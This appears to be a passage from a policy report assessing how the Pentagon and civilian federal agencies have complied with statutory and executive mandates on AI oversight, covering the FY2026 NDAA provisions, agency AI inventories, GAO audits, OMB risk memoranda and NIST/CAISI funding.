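Congress has more leverage when the Pentagon needs a law to act. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone work. A new unified combatant command requires authorisation in statute, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had already taken up a similar idea in June. Its summary describes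 "permitting" a robotic and autonomous systems command, although the Arms Control Association reports that the bill would mandate one.

An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress about the new command's powers and a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. Members could use those talks to ask for a stop command in every autonomous weapon, or for the waiver reports they have not seen, in exchange for the authority Hegseth wants. If Congress passes nothing, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

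## Pentagon bodies and AI assessments ordered by the 2026 defence act

In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress asked to be told about waivers for autonomous weapons. It also ordered the Pentagon to create a committee to plan for more advanced AI, a team to assess the AI models already in use, security rules for AI contractors, and a task force on places where staff can experiment safely. These four statutory mandates are a good test of what binding orders can get from a department whose own AI strategy puts speed first, because several of their deadlines have passed.

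| Section | Duty | Who is in charge | Deadlines | Money in the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1535 | A committee of senior officials plans for AI more advanced than any that exists | Deputy Secretary of Defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Committee: 1 April 2026. Report: 31 January 2027. Ends 31 December 2027 | None; the committee is to estimate future needs |
| 1533 | A team writes a framework for assessing AI models, and the Pentagon then assesses its major systems | Chief digital and AI officer, as head of the team | Team: 1 June 2026. Lead offices for each type of use: 1 January 2027. Framework: 1 June 2027. Assessments: 1 January 2028 | None |
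| 1513 | The Pentagon writes a security framework for the AI it buys and makes contractors follow it | Secretary of Defense | Status update: 16 June 2026. No date for the framework or the contract rules | None; the framework must identify funding |
| 1534 | A task force promotes "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for training and experiments | Chief digital and AI officer | Task force: 1 April 2026. Briefing: 1 August 2026. Ends 1 January 2030 | None; the task force is to save money through shared licences |

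### What the Pentagon has shown so far

By 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the steering committee existed or had met. That proves little, because Congress didn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. Until the report is due on 31 January, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the committee is active or doesn't exist.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon set up the assessment team by 1 June or sent the security update by 16 June. The committees would have learned of both privately, the first in a briefing.

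The sandbox task force may be a group that Collins (2026) described in July in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. (GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models.) The chief digital and AI officer's organisation had set up the group to speed the adoption of AI, and it was already streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division. But there is no public evidence that this is the task force Congress ordered, which has a wider membership and a list of duties concerning sandboxes.

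The next table applies Section 3's four grades. The last column gives the grade each provision would receive if the Pentagon did exactly what Congress required.

| Section | Grade that public evidence supports | Grade for full but minimal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1535, steering committee | None yet | Body created, plus a document |
| 1533, model assessment | None yet | Practice changed, if the assessments involve real tests |
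| 1513, contractor security | None yet | Practice changed, through contract terms |
| 1534, sandboxes | None yet; "body created" if the GenAI.mil group is the right one | Body created |

Even full compliance would not show that any outcome had improved. Compliance with Section 1513 would come closest, because the framework it requires must include measures of its own effectiveness.

### How a "shall" can still be weak

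#### No staff and few meetings

Only one of the steering committee's 13 named members works mainly on AI. Congress assigned the committee six subjects, including forecasting the path to AGI, assessing what adversaries will do with it, and working out how people could override it. The text reproduced in AGORA requires guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical".

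Congress gave the committee no staff or budget for this work. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that busy principals will send subordinates, who can write a report that satisfies Congress but can't settle disputes between the services. The committee continues for 11 months after January with nothing further to deliver, although it could use that time to get programme offices to adopt its ideas. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee in March, so at least one member of Congress is following it.

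Congress did require at least one meeting every three months. The Pentagon's own comparable body, the Responsible AI Working Council, has coordinated the department's work on trustworthy AI since May 2021, but it had no charter setting how often it should meet. GAO found that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, and four Pentagon bodies told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with.

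#### Terms the Pentagon can define for itself

Congress left AGI undefined (Section 1), and official language has since become looser. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the chief digital and AI officer's organisation the Super Intelligence Office. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that its mission and existing programmes did not change. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the wider government has also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate. If officials already call today's chatbots "super intelligence", they can more easily present an ordinary adoption plan as the forward planning that Congress ordered from the steering committee.

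The framework under section 1533 has a similar weakness. It must cover "compliance with ethical principles", but Congress didn't specify which principles. The Pentagon adopted its own in February 2020, then changed the emphasis in its January 2026 strategy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026, notes that under the new strategy Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon could therefore base the framework on either the 2020 principles or the 2026 strategy and argue that it had complied.

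Congress also set no minimum performance standard for any model. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly sensible, because a threshold in law would soon be out of date. But they find phrases such as "governance structures" and "ultimate use case-based risk" too vague for a committee to judge whether the team has done its job.

#### Which systems the Pentagon must assess

By 1 January 2028 the Pentagon must assess all its "major" AI systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the definition, and a system has to meet every part of it:

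- It is part of an important information system or materially affects one. "Important" here means that the government classes the information system as high-impact, or that a compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's business functions.

Congress also excluded systems used only for research, development, testing or evaluation that the Pentagon has not deployed for operational use.

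The Pentagon would have to assess a payroll assistant with 5,000 users if tampering with it could disrupt soldiers' pay, but it would not have to assess a model that ranks targets for 60 analysts at one headquarters, however many strikes depend on it. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how many employees a bad system would affect, but a poor measure of the harm it could do to anyone else. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about experimental systems, which may be the most powerful ones the Pentagon has.

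The team's other duties are wider. Its framework must cover AI models the department currently uses, however many users they have, and the team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models. The Pentagon could therefore choose to assess the targeting model. The department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, and a committee could ask how many of them count as major.

Congress set no consequence for a system that does badly in an assessment, so the Pentagon could find that a model often fails and keep using it without violating section 1533. A funding limit like the one section 1509 places on the command network would have made funding depend on the result.

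#### Briefings and dates

The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the four dated steps. If it misses a step, the 30 days never begin, so the committees may hear nothing unless they notice the missed date and ask.

The deadlines also lag behind the technology. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, where Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The framework for assessing such models is due nine months after that date, and the assessments are due 16 months after it. By then the companies will probably have replaced the versions that staff began with. Congress required only one round of assessments, but the framework has to set time periods for validating models, and the team could use those to require retests.

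President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security adds to the problem by giving the Pentagon 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to change its buying procedures so that it can bring in the most advanced models quickly. The team's guidelines have no deadline of their own, and the framework comes eight months later. Its tests may therefore have to fit buying procedures that already exist.

The act also does not list the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office does the Pentagon's independent testing, among the team's members, though the Secretary may add the office. It would have had little capacity to spare anyway, because in May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has partly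 recovered since.

### Security rules that reach contractors

Section 1513 has the best chance of changing what companies do, because the Pentagon can write its requirements into contracts. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and apply to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and data. Contractors would need to give the most capable systems protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

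A company that wants the contract would have to comply. The Pentagon already has a way to check, because the framework is to extend its certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity. That scheme became final in autumn 2025, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or for the rules that would bind contractors. The Secretary must amend the Pentagon's procurement regulations "or take other similar action", which could be much softer than a regulation. He must also weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefit. Under a strategy that treats delay as the greater risk, that could justify very light rules. However, Kraus sees cybersecurity as one area where Congress and the Pentagon want similar things, since Hegseth's own account of responsible AI includes employing it securely. If cheap talk works between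 allies, section 1513 should have more effect than the ethics clause in section 1533.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026. The Secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate. Section 1513 sets none of these deadlines. However, the bill is narrower, since it mainly covers reporting problems to the Pentagon, and its accompanying guidance is voluntary.

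### Sandboxes

The sandbox task force requires the least change from the Pentagon, which already wants its staff to use AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) lists practical jobs such as inventorying existing tools, matching them to common needs and speeding up security approvals. Sandboxes could improve safety if staff found a model's failures there instead of in operations. But Congress did not tell the task force to collect those failures or pass them to the assessment team, although the same official leads both.

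Basumallik and colleagues raise a different gap, which is how a successful experiment moves from the sandbox into use. If the task force settles that, it will be deciding when a tool is ready, which is close to the assessment framework's purpose. The task force's briefing was due ten months before the framework.

### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532, one of these provisions, excludes the models of DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, by name, so it needs no framework, committee or definition of ethics. According to ETO, the Pentagon had 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to exclude the models and remove them from its systems. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that contractors may not use them either. Waivers are available for purposes such as research, training and counterterrorism.

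In the fiscal 2019 act, Congress barred telecommunications equipment from companies such as Huawei, and the law firm Freshfields treats the AI ban as the next step in the same effort to clear the defence supply chain. A parallel provision for the intelligence agencies gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write initial standards, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*.

Published summaries differ on which AI section 1532 bans. WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service say the ban covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus reads it as covering only DeepSeek and companies linked to High Flyer, with a duty to consider guidance about the rest. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* supports Kraus's reading, because it defines "covered artificial intelligence" by those two names and puts other firms in a separate category of "covered artificial intelligence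 companies". A contractor that uses a model from another Chinese company would therefore need to check the statute itself.

An evaluator can check this ban more easily than any of the four mandates, because DeepSeek's software either runs on a network or doesn't. The records to ask for are the orders to block and remove it, the contract clause that extends the ban to suppliers, and any waivers.

Credit is harder to assign. In January 2025, almost 11 months before the act, the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek and the Pentagon began blocking it on its networks. Congress added a rule that a later secretary can't simply drop, and extended it to contractors. If contractors removed the models after December 2025, the act would deserve much of the credit, because the Pentagon's own block did not reach their systems.

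The ban was also easy to comply with, because American models could replace DeepSeek's and no sizeable programme depended on DeepSeek. In Section 2's model, the cost of complying was close to zero, so even a small penalty would have been enough to secure compliance. The ban therefore doesn't show that Congress can get a costly testing regime just by naming a product and setting a short deadline.

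### The earlier round of AI mandates

Congress gave the Pentagon an earlier order of this kind in section 238 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which required the Secretary of Defense to set up activities to coordinate how the department develops and adopts AI. The Pentagon had already created its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, two months before the act became law. Officials may have seen drafts, but judging by the timing alone, section 238 was not a major reason for the centre's creation.

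The most durable product of section 238 is its definition of "artificial intelligence", which Congress wrote in 2018 and uses again in sections 1513, 1533, 1534 and 1535. The Pentagon closed the centre in 2022 and gave its work to the new chief digital and AI officer. In June 2026, Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed updating section 238 to put that officer in charge of the activities by law.

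The chief digital and AI officer has meanwhile lost rank. A 2021 memo created an "empowered" post reporting to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the post below the under secretary for research and engineering. Four months later Congress made the same officer head of the assessment team, which must get the armed services and the combatant commands to cooperate.

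#### What auditors asked for

GAO's audits cover the years between the two rounds, and its recommendations show how far unenforceable requests got on the same subjects.

In 2022, GAO recommended that the Pentagon improve its AI strategy and keep it current. The department issued a new strategy in November 2023 and set up a yearly review in its March 2024 guidance, which GAO accepted as meeting the intent of its recommendation. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy with quite different priorities.

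Progress on the workforce has been slower. GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and asked it to assign someone to finish that work and set a timeline. The Pentagon partially agreed. GAO's October 2026 review still lists its earlier workforce recommendations as open, along with others on how Pentagon bodies collaborate on AI.

The third subject was buying AI. In 2023 GAO found that many parts of the Pentagon were acquiring AI without department-wide guidance on how to do it, as FEDweek reported. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the agencies GAO spoke to, including the Pentagon, did not regularly collect and share lessons from their AI purchases. Some officials also had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. The guidelines in section 1533 would fill part of this gap,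 but even if the Pentagon finishes them with the framework in June 2027, they will come four years after GAO reported the problem.

In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) also found that the Pentagon's AI office had overdue work. More than a year later, Congress gave the office two more bodies to run.

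#### What the 2026 review found

GAO's October 2026 review began with a soft directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for it in the report on its fiscal 2025 bill, and GAO spent two years on it.

The review bears directly on whether the office can carry out section 1533. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts for Responsible AI, including an ethicist. As of February 2026 the office had filled three, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 tasks, and 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026. These shortfalls concern the Pentagon's own plan rather than the 2026 act, but the same office has to carry out both.

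GAO also asked ten Pentagon bodies about one AI use each. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or taken steps towards one. There was less evidence that practice had changed. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said no requirements for their chosen system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. GAO notes that ten cases can't represent all 378. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if an agency finds it easier to create an oversight body than to change how it runs a system.

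An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. This points to a practical obstacle for the new framework, because section 1533 calls for documentation of how models were developed, but the Pentagon can assess only the information its contracts entitle it to see.

The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring the department by law to carry out the older recommendations. The work would fall largely to the AI office, whose officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

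## Civilian agencies: AI inventories, risk rules and testing

Outsiders can check AI use at civilian agencies more easily than at the Pentagon, because civilian agencies must publish lists of the systems they use. President Trump ordered the first lists in December 2020, and Congress made them a legal requirement two years later. The White House budget office, OMB, has since used the lists to track compliance with its rules on testing risky systems. The lists provide several years of public evidence about presidential orders, statutes and OMB memoranda on the same subject.

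### Who had to do what, and by when

Agencies' AI inventories began with Executive Order 13960, in which Trump told agencies to list their uses of AI every year, share the lists with each other and then publish them. The order set nine principles, including that AI should be "safe, secure, and resilient", and agencies had to identify any use that conflicted with them and write a plan to fix it. Trump exempted the military, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. In autumn 2021, a council of the agencies' chief information officers issued guidance that set March 2022 as the publication date.

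An earlier order, from 2019, covered the AI that agencies regulate, not the AI they use. It required OMB to explain how agencies should approach this regulation, and agencies with regulatory powers then had until May 2021 to publish plans.

Congress passed the AI in Government Act in the same month as Trump's inventory order. OMB had until October 2021 to issue a memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI, and agencies had until April 2022 to publish plans for following it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the government's hiring rules, had to send Congress a plan for an AI job category by May 2021. By July 2022 it had to create the category and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed. Congress then required the inventories by law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA.

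OMB issued its memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024, almost two and a half years late. The memorandum set minimum practices for AI that affects the public's rights or safety, and agencies had to meet them by 1 December 2024 or ask for an extension. Agencies also had to publish compliance plans in September 2024 and update them every two years until 2036, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

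In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order behind that memorandum, and in April OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. OMB based the new memorandum on both statutes and on Trump's 2020 order and a newer one. It gave agencies 365 days to put minimum practices in place for each "high-impact" AI system or stop using it.

| Instrument | Duty | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | Agencies that regulate publish plans for regulating AI | May 2021 | 5 of about 41 had done so by November 2022 |
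| Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) | Agencies publish lists of their AI uses | March 2022 | 17 of 78 parent agencies had done so by November 2022 |
| AI in Government Act (December 2020) | OMB issues a memorandum on AI | October 2021 | OMB issued it in March 2024 |
| AI in Government Act | OPM creates an AI job category and estimates staffing | July 2022 | By May 2024 OPM had made the estimate but not created the category |
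| Advancing American AI Act (December 2022) | Agencies keep inventories as a legal duty | Ongoing | 41 agencies reported uses in 2025 |
| OMB memorandum M-24-10 (March 2024) | Agencies meet minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety | 1 December 2024 | OMB replaced it four months after the deadline |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies meet minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it | 3 April 2026 | Some agencies complied, some relabelled systems, and several published no update |

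### What the Stanford study counted

The 2022 figures in the table come from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). The Stanford researchers split the two orders and the AI in Government Act into 45 duties and searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one. Where the wording was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt. They could confirm that agencies had carried out only 11 duties, or 12 going by the paper's percentages. Agencies had missed seven, and the researchers could not tell from public evidence whether the other 26 had been done.

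Agencies had visibly carried out 39% of the duties in the 2019 order, 13% of those in the inventory order and 17% of those in the Act. None of the Act's four duties with deadlines was complete. This is weak evidence that executive orders work better than statutes, because the Act seems to have contained only six of the duties counted. The duties with deadlines also fell mostly on OMB and OPM. OMB normally presses other agencies to meet deadlines, and few people in the executive branch are in a position to press OMB when it is late.

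The agencies' regulatory plans varied widely. The Energy Department's had "None" under every heading, which satisfied the instruction to publish a plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, more than 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. It had already worked extensively on an AI strategy, so the order may have prompted it only to write that work down.

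Agencies could also fairly say that nobody had told them whether they were covered. The 2019 order applied to agencies chosen by a White House committee. Lawrence and colleagues asked a committee member for the list, got no answer and had to estimate it. It was also unclear which agencies had to publish inventories. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that might have been covered, 168 appeared in no inventory, either their own or a parent's. Larger agencies did better. Of the 37 parent agencies with more than 400 staff, 16 had published an inventory.

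The instructions also did not say whether an agency with no AI had to file an empty inventory. A missing inventory could therefore mean that an agency used no AI or that it had ignored the order. An empty inventory also did not prove that an agency used no AI. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published one, although an earlier study for a federal advisory body had found AI in use there.

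### GAO's 35 recommendations

In December 2023, GAO published an audit of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses for fiscal 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation, and three had reported none. Five inventories were complete. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing entry for whether a system was in use, and two included items that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met every AI requirement specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

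GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and in April 2026 it still listed only four as implemented. Its latest agency notes date from 2024, so some agencies may have done more than the list shows.

| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Listed as implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct AI inventories | 15 | 0 |
| A plan to bring each AI use into line with the 2020 order, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
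| Plans for regulating AI, and a list of the agencies that need one | 5 | 1 |
| Government-wide guidance from OMB | 2 | 1 |
| OPM's work on AI staff | 3 | 2 |

The ten recommendations in the second row matter most for safety, because they concern the part of Trump's order that could have taken a bad system out of use. Most of the agencies told GAO they would finish a plan by a later date. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it had a governance plan in operation but did not supply the documents. Three and a half years after the order, GAO had not confirmed a finished plan at any of the ten agencies.

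One of the four successes has also lapsed. GAO had asked OMB for a public roadmap of its coming AI guidance. OMB disagreed, but GAO closed the recommendation as implemented in July 2024 because Biden's 2023 order contained a schedule of actions. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### The inventories now

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, up from 710 at 21 agencies in 2023. Nine agencies reported for the first time. Some of the growth probably reflects clearer instructions from OMB, though agencies still differ on what counts as a use. Some listed programming languages such as R, and others did not. Because of these differences, and because GAO's figure for fiscal 2022 was higher than Brookings' for 2023, the totals are not a reliable measure of how much AI the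 government uses.

The inventories leave out the Pentagon, some intelligence agencies, and uses for national security or research. They also omit the AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Trump created in 2025.

Agencies have also had to mark their riskiest uses. They flagged 351 in 2024, or 16.5% of the total, and 445 in 2025, or 12.3%. Between the two years, the test changed from whether AI could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, under Biden, to whether it is "the principal basis" for the outcome, under Trump.

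Brookings could match about 207 of the uses flagged in 2024 to entries in the 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of them in the stricter category and removed 32. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, including machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also moved eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 into the stricter category.

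### Were risky systems tested or withdrawn?

Under M-25-21, agencies must test a high-impact system before deploying it, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm, train the people who use it, and give those affected a way to appeal. In the 2025 inventories, more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about these safeguards. Agencies compiled those inventories before the 3 April 2026 deadline, so the figure does not show how many missed it.

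For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared AI inventories from before and after the deadline. The strongest evidence of change came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and the State Department's new inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired.

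Under the grades in Section 3, stopping a deployed system counts as "practice changed". Completed inventory fields are harder to grade because an entry about testing does not show how good the test was. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and an independent review as incomplete. Neither of the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had an entry describing an appeal process.

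#### Changing the label

Other agencies removed the obligation by reclassifying their systems. The Energy Department took the high-impact label off two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA did the same for a records management system. These decisions may have been right, since an office assistant does not obviously make decisions that affect people's rights. But outsiders who see only the new label can't tell whether the agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the obligation.

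Agencies judge similar cases differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed uses from the category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept uses in the category when their output was not the "sole basis" for a decision. An earlier FedScoop review of compliance plans found that agencies also differed in how many steps they took to decide.

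FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (August 2026) reports that OPM has since taken the view that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which would exclude a large class of systems. If a tool ranks 2,000 applicants and a manager considers only the top 20, an agency could argue that the AI was not the principal basis for the hiring decision because the manager made it, even though the other 1,980 were excluded because of their ranking.

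Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that M-25-21 also has formal exceptions. Small pilots can be exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can waive a required practice that would raise overall risk or impede critical operations. Agencies have barely used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Agencies have little reason to ask for waivers, which they must report, when they can remove all the duties at once by relabeling a system as not high-impact.

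The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known the deadline for a year, and many of the practices had been in OMB's guidance since March 2024. FedScoop reported no penalty for any agency that missed the deadline.

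There is little evidence that listing a system made an agency test or withdraw it. Trump's 2020 order required agencies to list their systems and fix or retire bad ones, but GAO could not confirm that agencies had written the plans for fixing or retiring them. Withdrawals appeared when OMB set a deadline for agencies to make their systems comply or stop using them. The inventories did make the results visible to outsiders, who would not otherwise have known that the EPA had relabelled its records system the same month.

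#### Tests that the contract left out

An agency that buys its AI may be unable to test it properly, even if OMB requires it to. GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchases, mentioned in Section 8, covered the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA). GAO examined 13 purchases in detail and analysed 44 contracts and agreements.

In one case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. They told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the supplier to test the planning features after the award. In another case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot it had not requested.

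OMB's guidance on buying AI, issued alongside M-25-21, "encourages" agencies to test products before they award a contract and throughout their use. It also directs them to share what they learn through an online repository. Officials at all four agencies said they were not ready to share lessons because their own policies did not require them to collect any. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change those policies. If they do, OMB's directive will have become an internal rule, but only after GAO's recommendation. Brookings cites a separate GAO finding that OMB's guidance does not fully address the privacy risks of AI.

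### What the law secured and what OMB chose

The change of president in January 2025 is close to the test that Section 3 proposed for overlapping orders, because Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order while the statutes stayed in force. OMB then replaced the memorandum based on that order. Agencies kept their inventories, chief AI officers and most of the minimum practices for risky AI, but the government dropped the section of AI.gov that had collected every agency's inventory and compliance plan.

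Statutes can explain only part of this. Congress had required the inventories and a memorandum from OMB, so OMB could not lawfully end the inventories or rescind the memorandum without replacing it. But Trump's own 2020 order also required the inventories, and he had no reason to revoke it. Because the order and the statute overlapped, the inventories' survival is weaker evidence that the statute had an effect.

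The testing rules depend much less on Congress. According to GAO's summary, the AI in Government Act directs OMB to cover topics such as barriers to using AI, best practices for preventing discrimination and a template for agencies' plans. The summary does not mention testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards or a duty to stop using a system that fails. OMB chose to add those requirements under both administrations. A future OMB director could remove them with a new memorandum, but agencies would still have to publish their inventories.

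OMB also worked much faster for the president than for Congress. It missed the Act's deadline by almost two and a half years, but took only about three months to produce a new memorandum after Trump revoked Biden's order. The second memorandum was easier because OMB could reuse much of the first. During the earlier delay, the Act was useful mainly because it imposed a legal duty on OMB that GAO could audit. GAO's recommendation on the memorandum was still open in April 2026 because, as of GAO's last check, OMB had not supplied the template.

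### A voluntary framework from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes measurement methods and standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. In 2020 the House Appropriations Committee told NIST in report language to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Congress gave NIST the same task by law, with a two-year deadline, in the National AI Initiative Act, part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA that took effect on 1 January 2021. NIST released the framework in January 2023, within weeks of the deadline.

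This is a better record than that of the AI in Government Act, for two fairly clear reasons. The task belonged to a single agency, NIST, which routinely writes such documents. NIST was also already working in the field, and had published a plan for federal involvement in AI standards in August 2019 under Trump's first AI order. The report language, the statute and NIST's own interest all favored the same work, so it is impossible to say how much credit the committee deserves.

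The framework is not binding, and Congress did not tell agencies to follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and more than 20 other organisations cited its "widespread adoption" in a 2026 letter asking the U.S. House members who oversee NIST's budget for more NIST funding, but they gave no figures. The House Appropriations Committee's report on the fiscal 2027 bill (2026) only "encourages NIST to consider" writing a version for specific federal systems, so NIST could comply without writing one.

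### Money for testing AI models

NIST's testing body has a weaker legal basis than the framework. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and no statute required it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and refocused it on national security risks and foreign models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the new focus and asked Congress to give the center enough resources and authority.

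Congress has steered NIST's AI budget mainly through report language. For fiscal 2026, the negotiators' statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of AI work through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI much less and still followed the statement. Section 4 of the act gives the statement the same effect as a conference committee's, which does not by itself make it law (Section 5).

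| Fiscal year | Sum named | What is known about the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No final statement; a stopgap law covered the whole year | CAISI received $10 million; NIST planned $18 million for AI and quantum work together |
| 2026 | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work; up to $10 million for CAISI | CAISI received $10 million |
| 2027 | President's request: $27 million for CAISI. House committee: up to $15 million | Unsettled in November 2026 |

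According to FedScoop, the $10 million for 2026 equalled what CAISI had received in each of the previous two years. It received that amount in 2025 even though appropriators issued no final instructions that year. NIST's 2025 slides, *Budget Updates and Discussion*, showed a flat research budget of $857 million and the agency's $18 million plan for AI and quantum. CAISI's steady funding suggests that the instructions did not determine the amount from year to year. NIST may have carried the earlier figure forward, as a stopgap law encourages agencies to do.

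None of these figures is what CAISI actually spent. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (Szakal, 2026), a later set of slides, shows that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan in March, more than five months into the fiscal year. CAISI also had money beyond what the appropriators' statement provided. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, including a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which OMB and GSA run.

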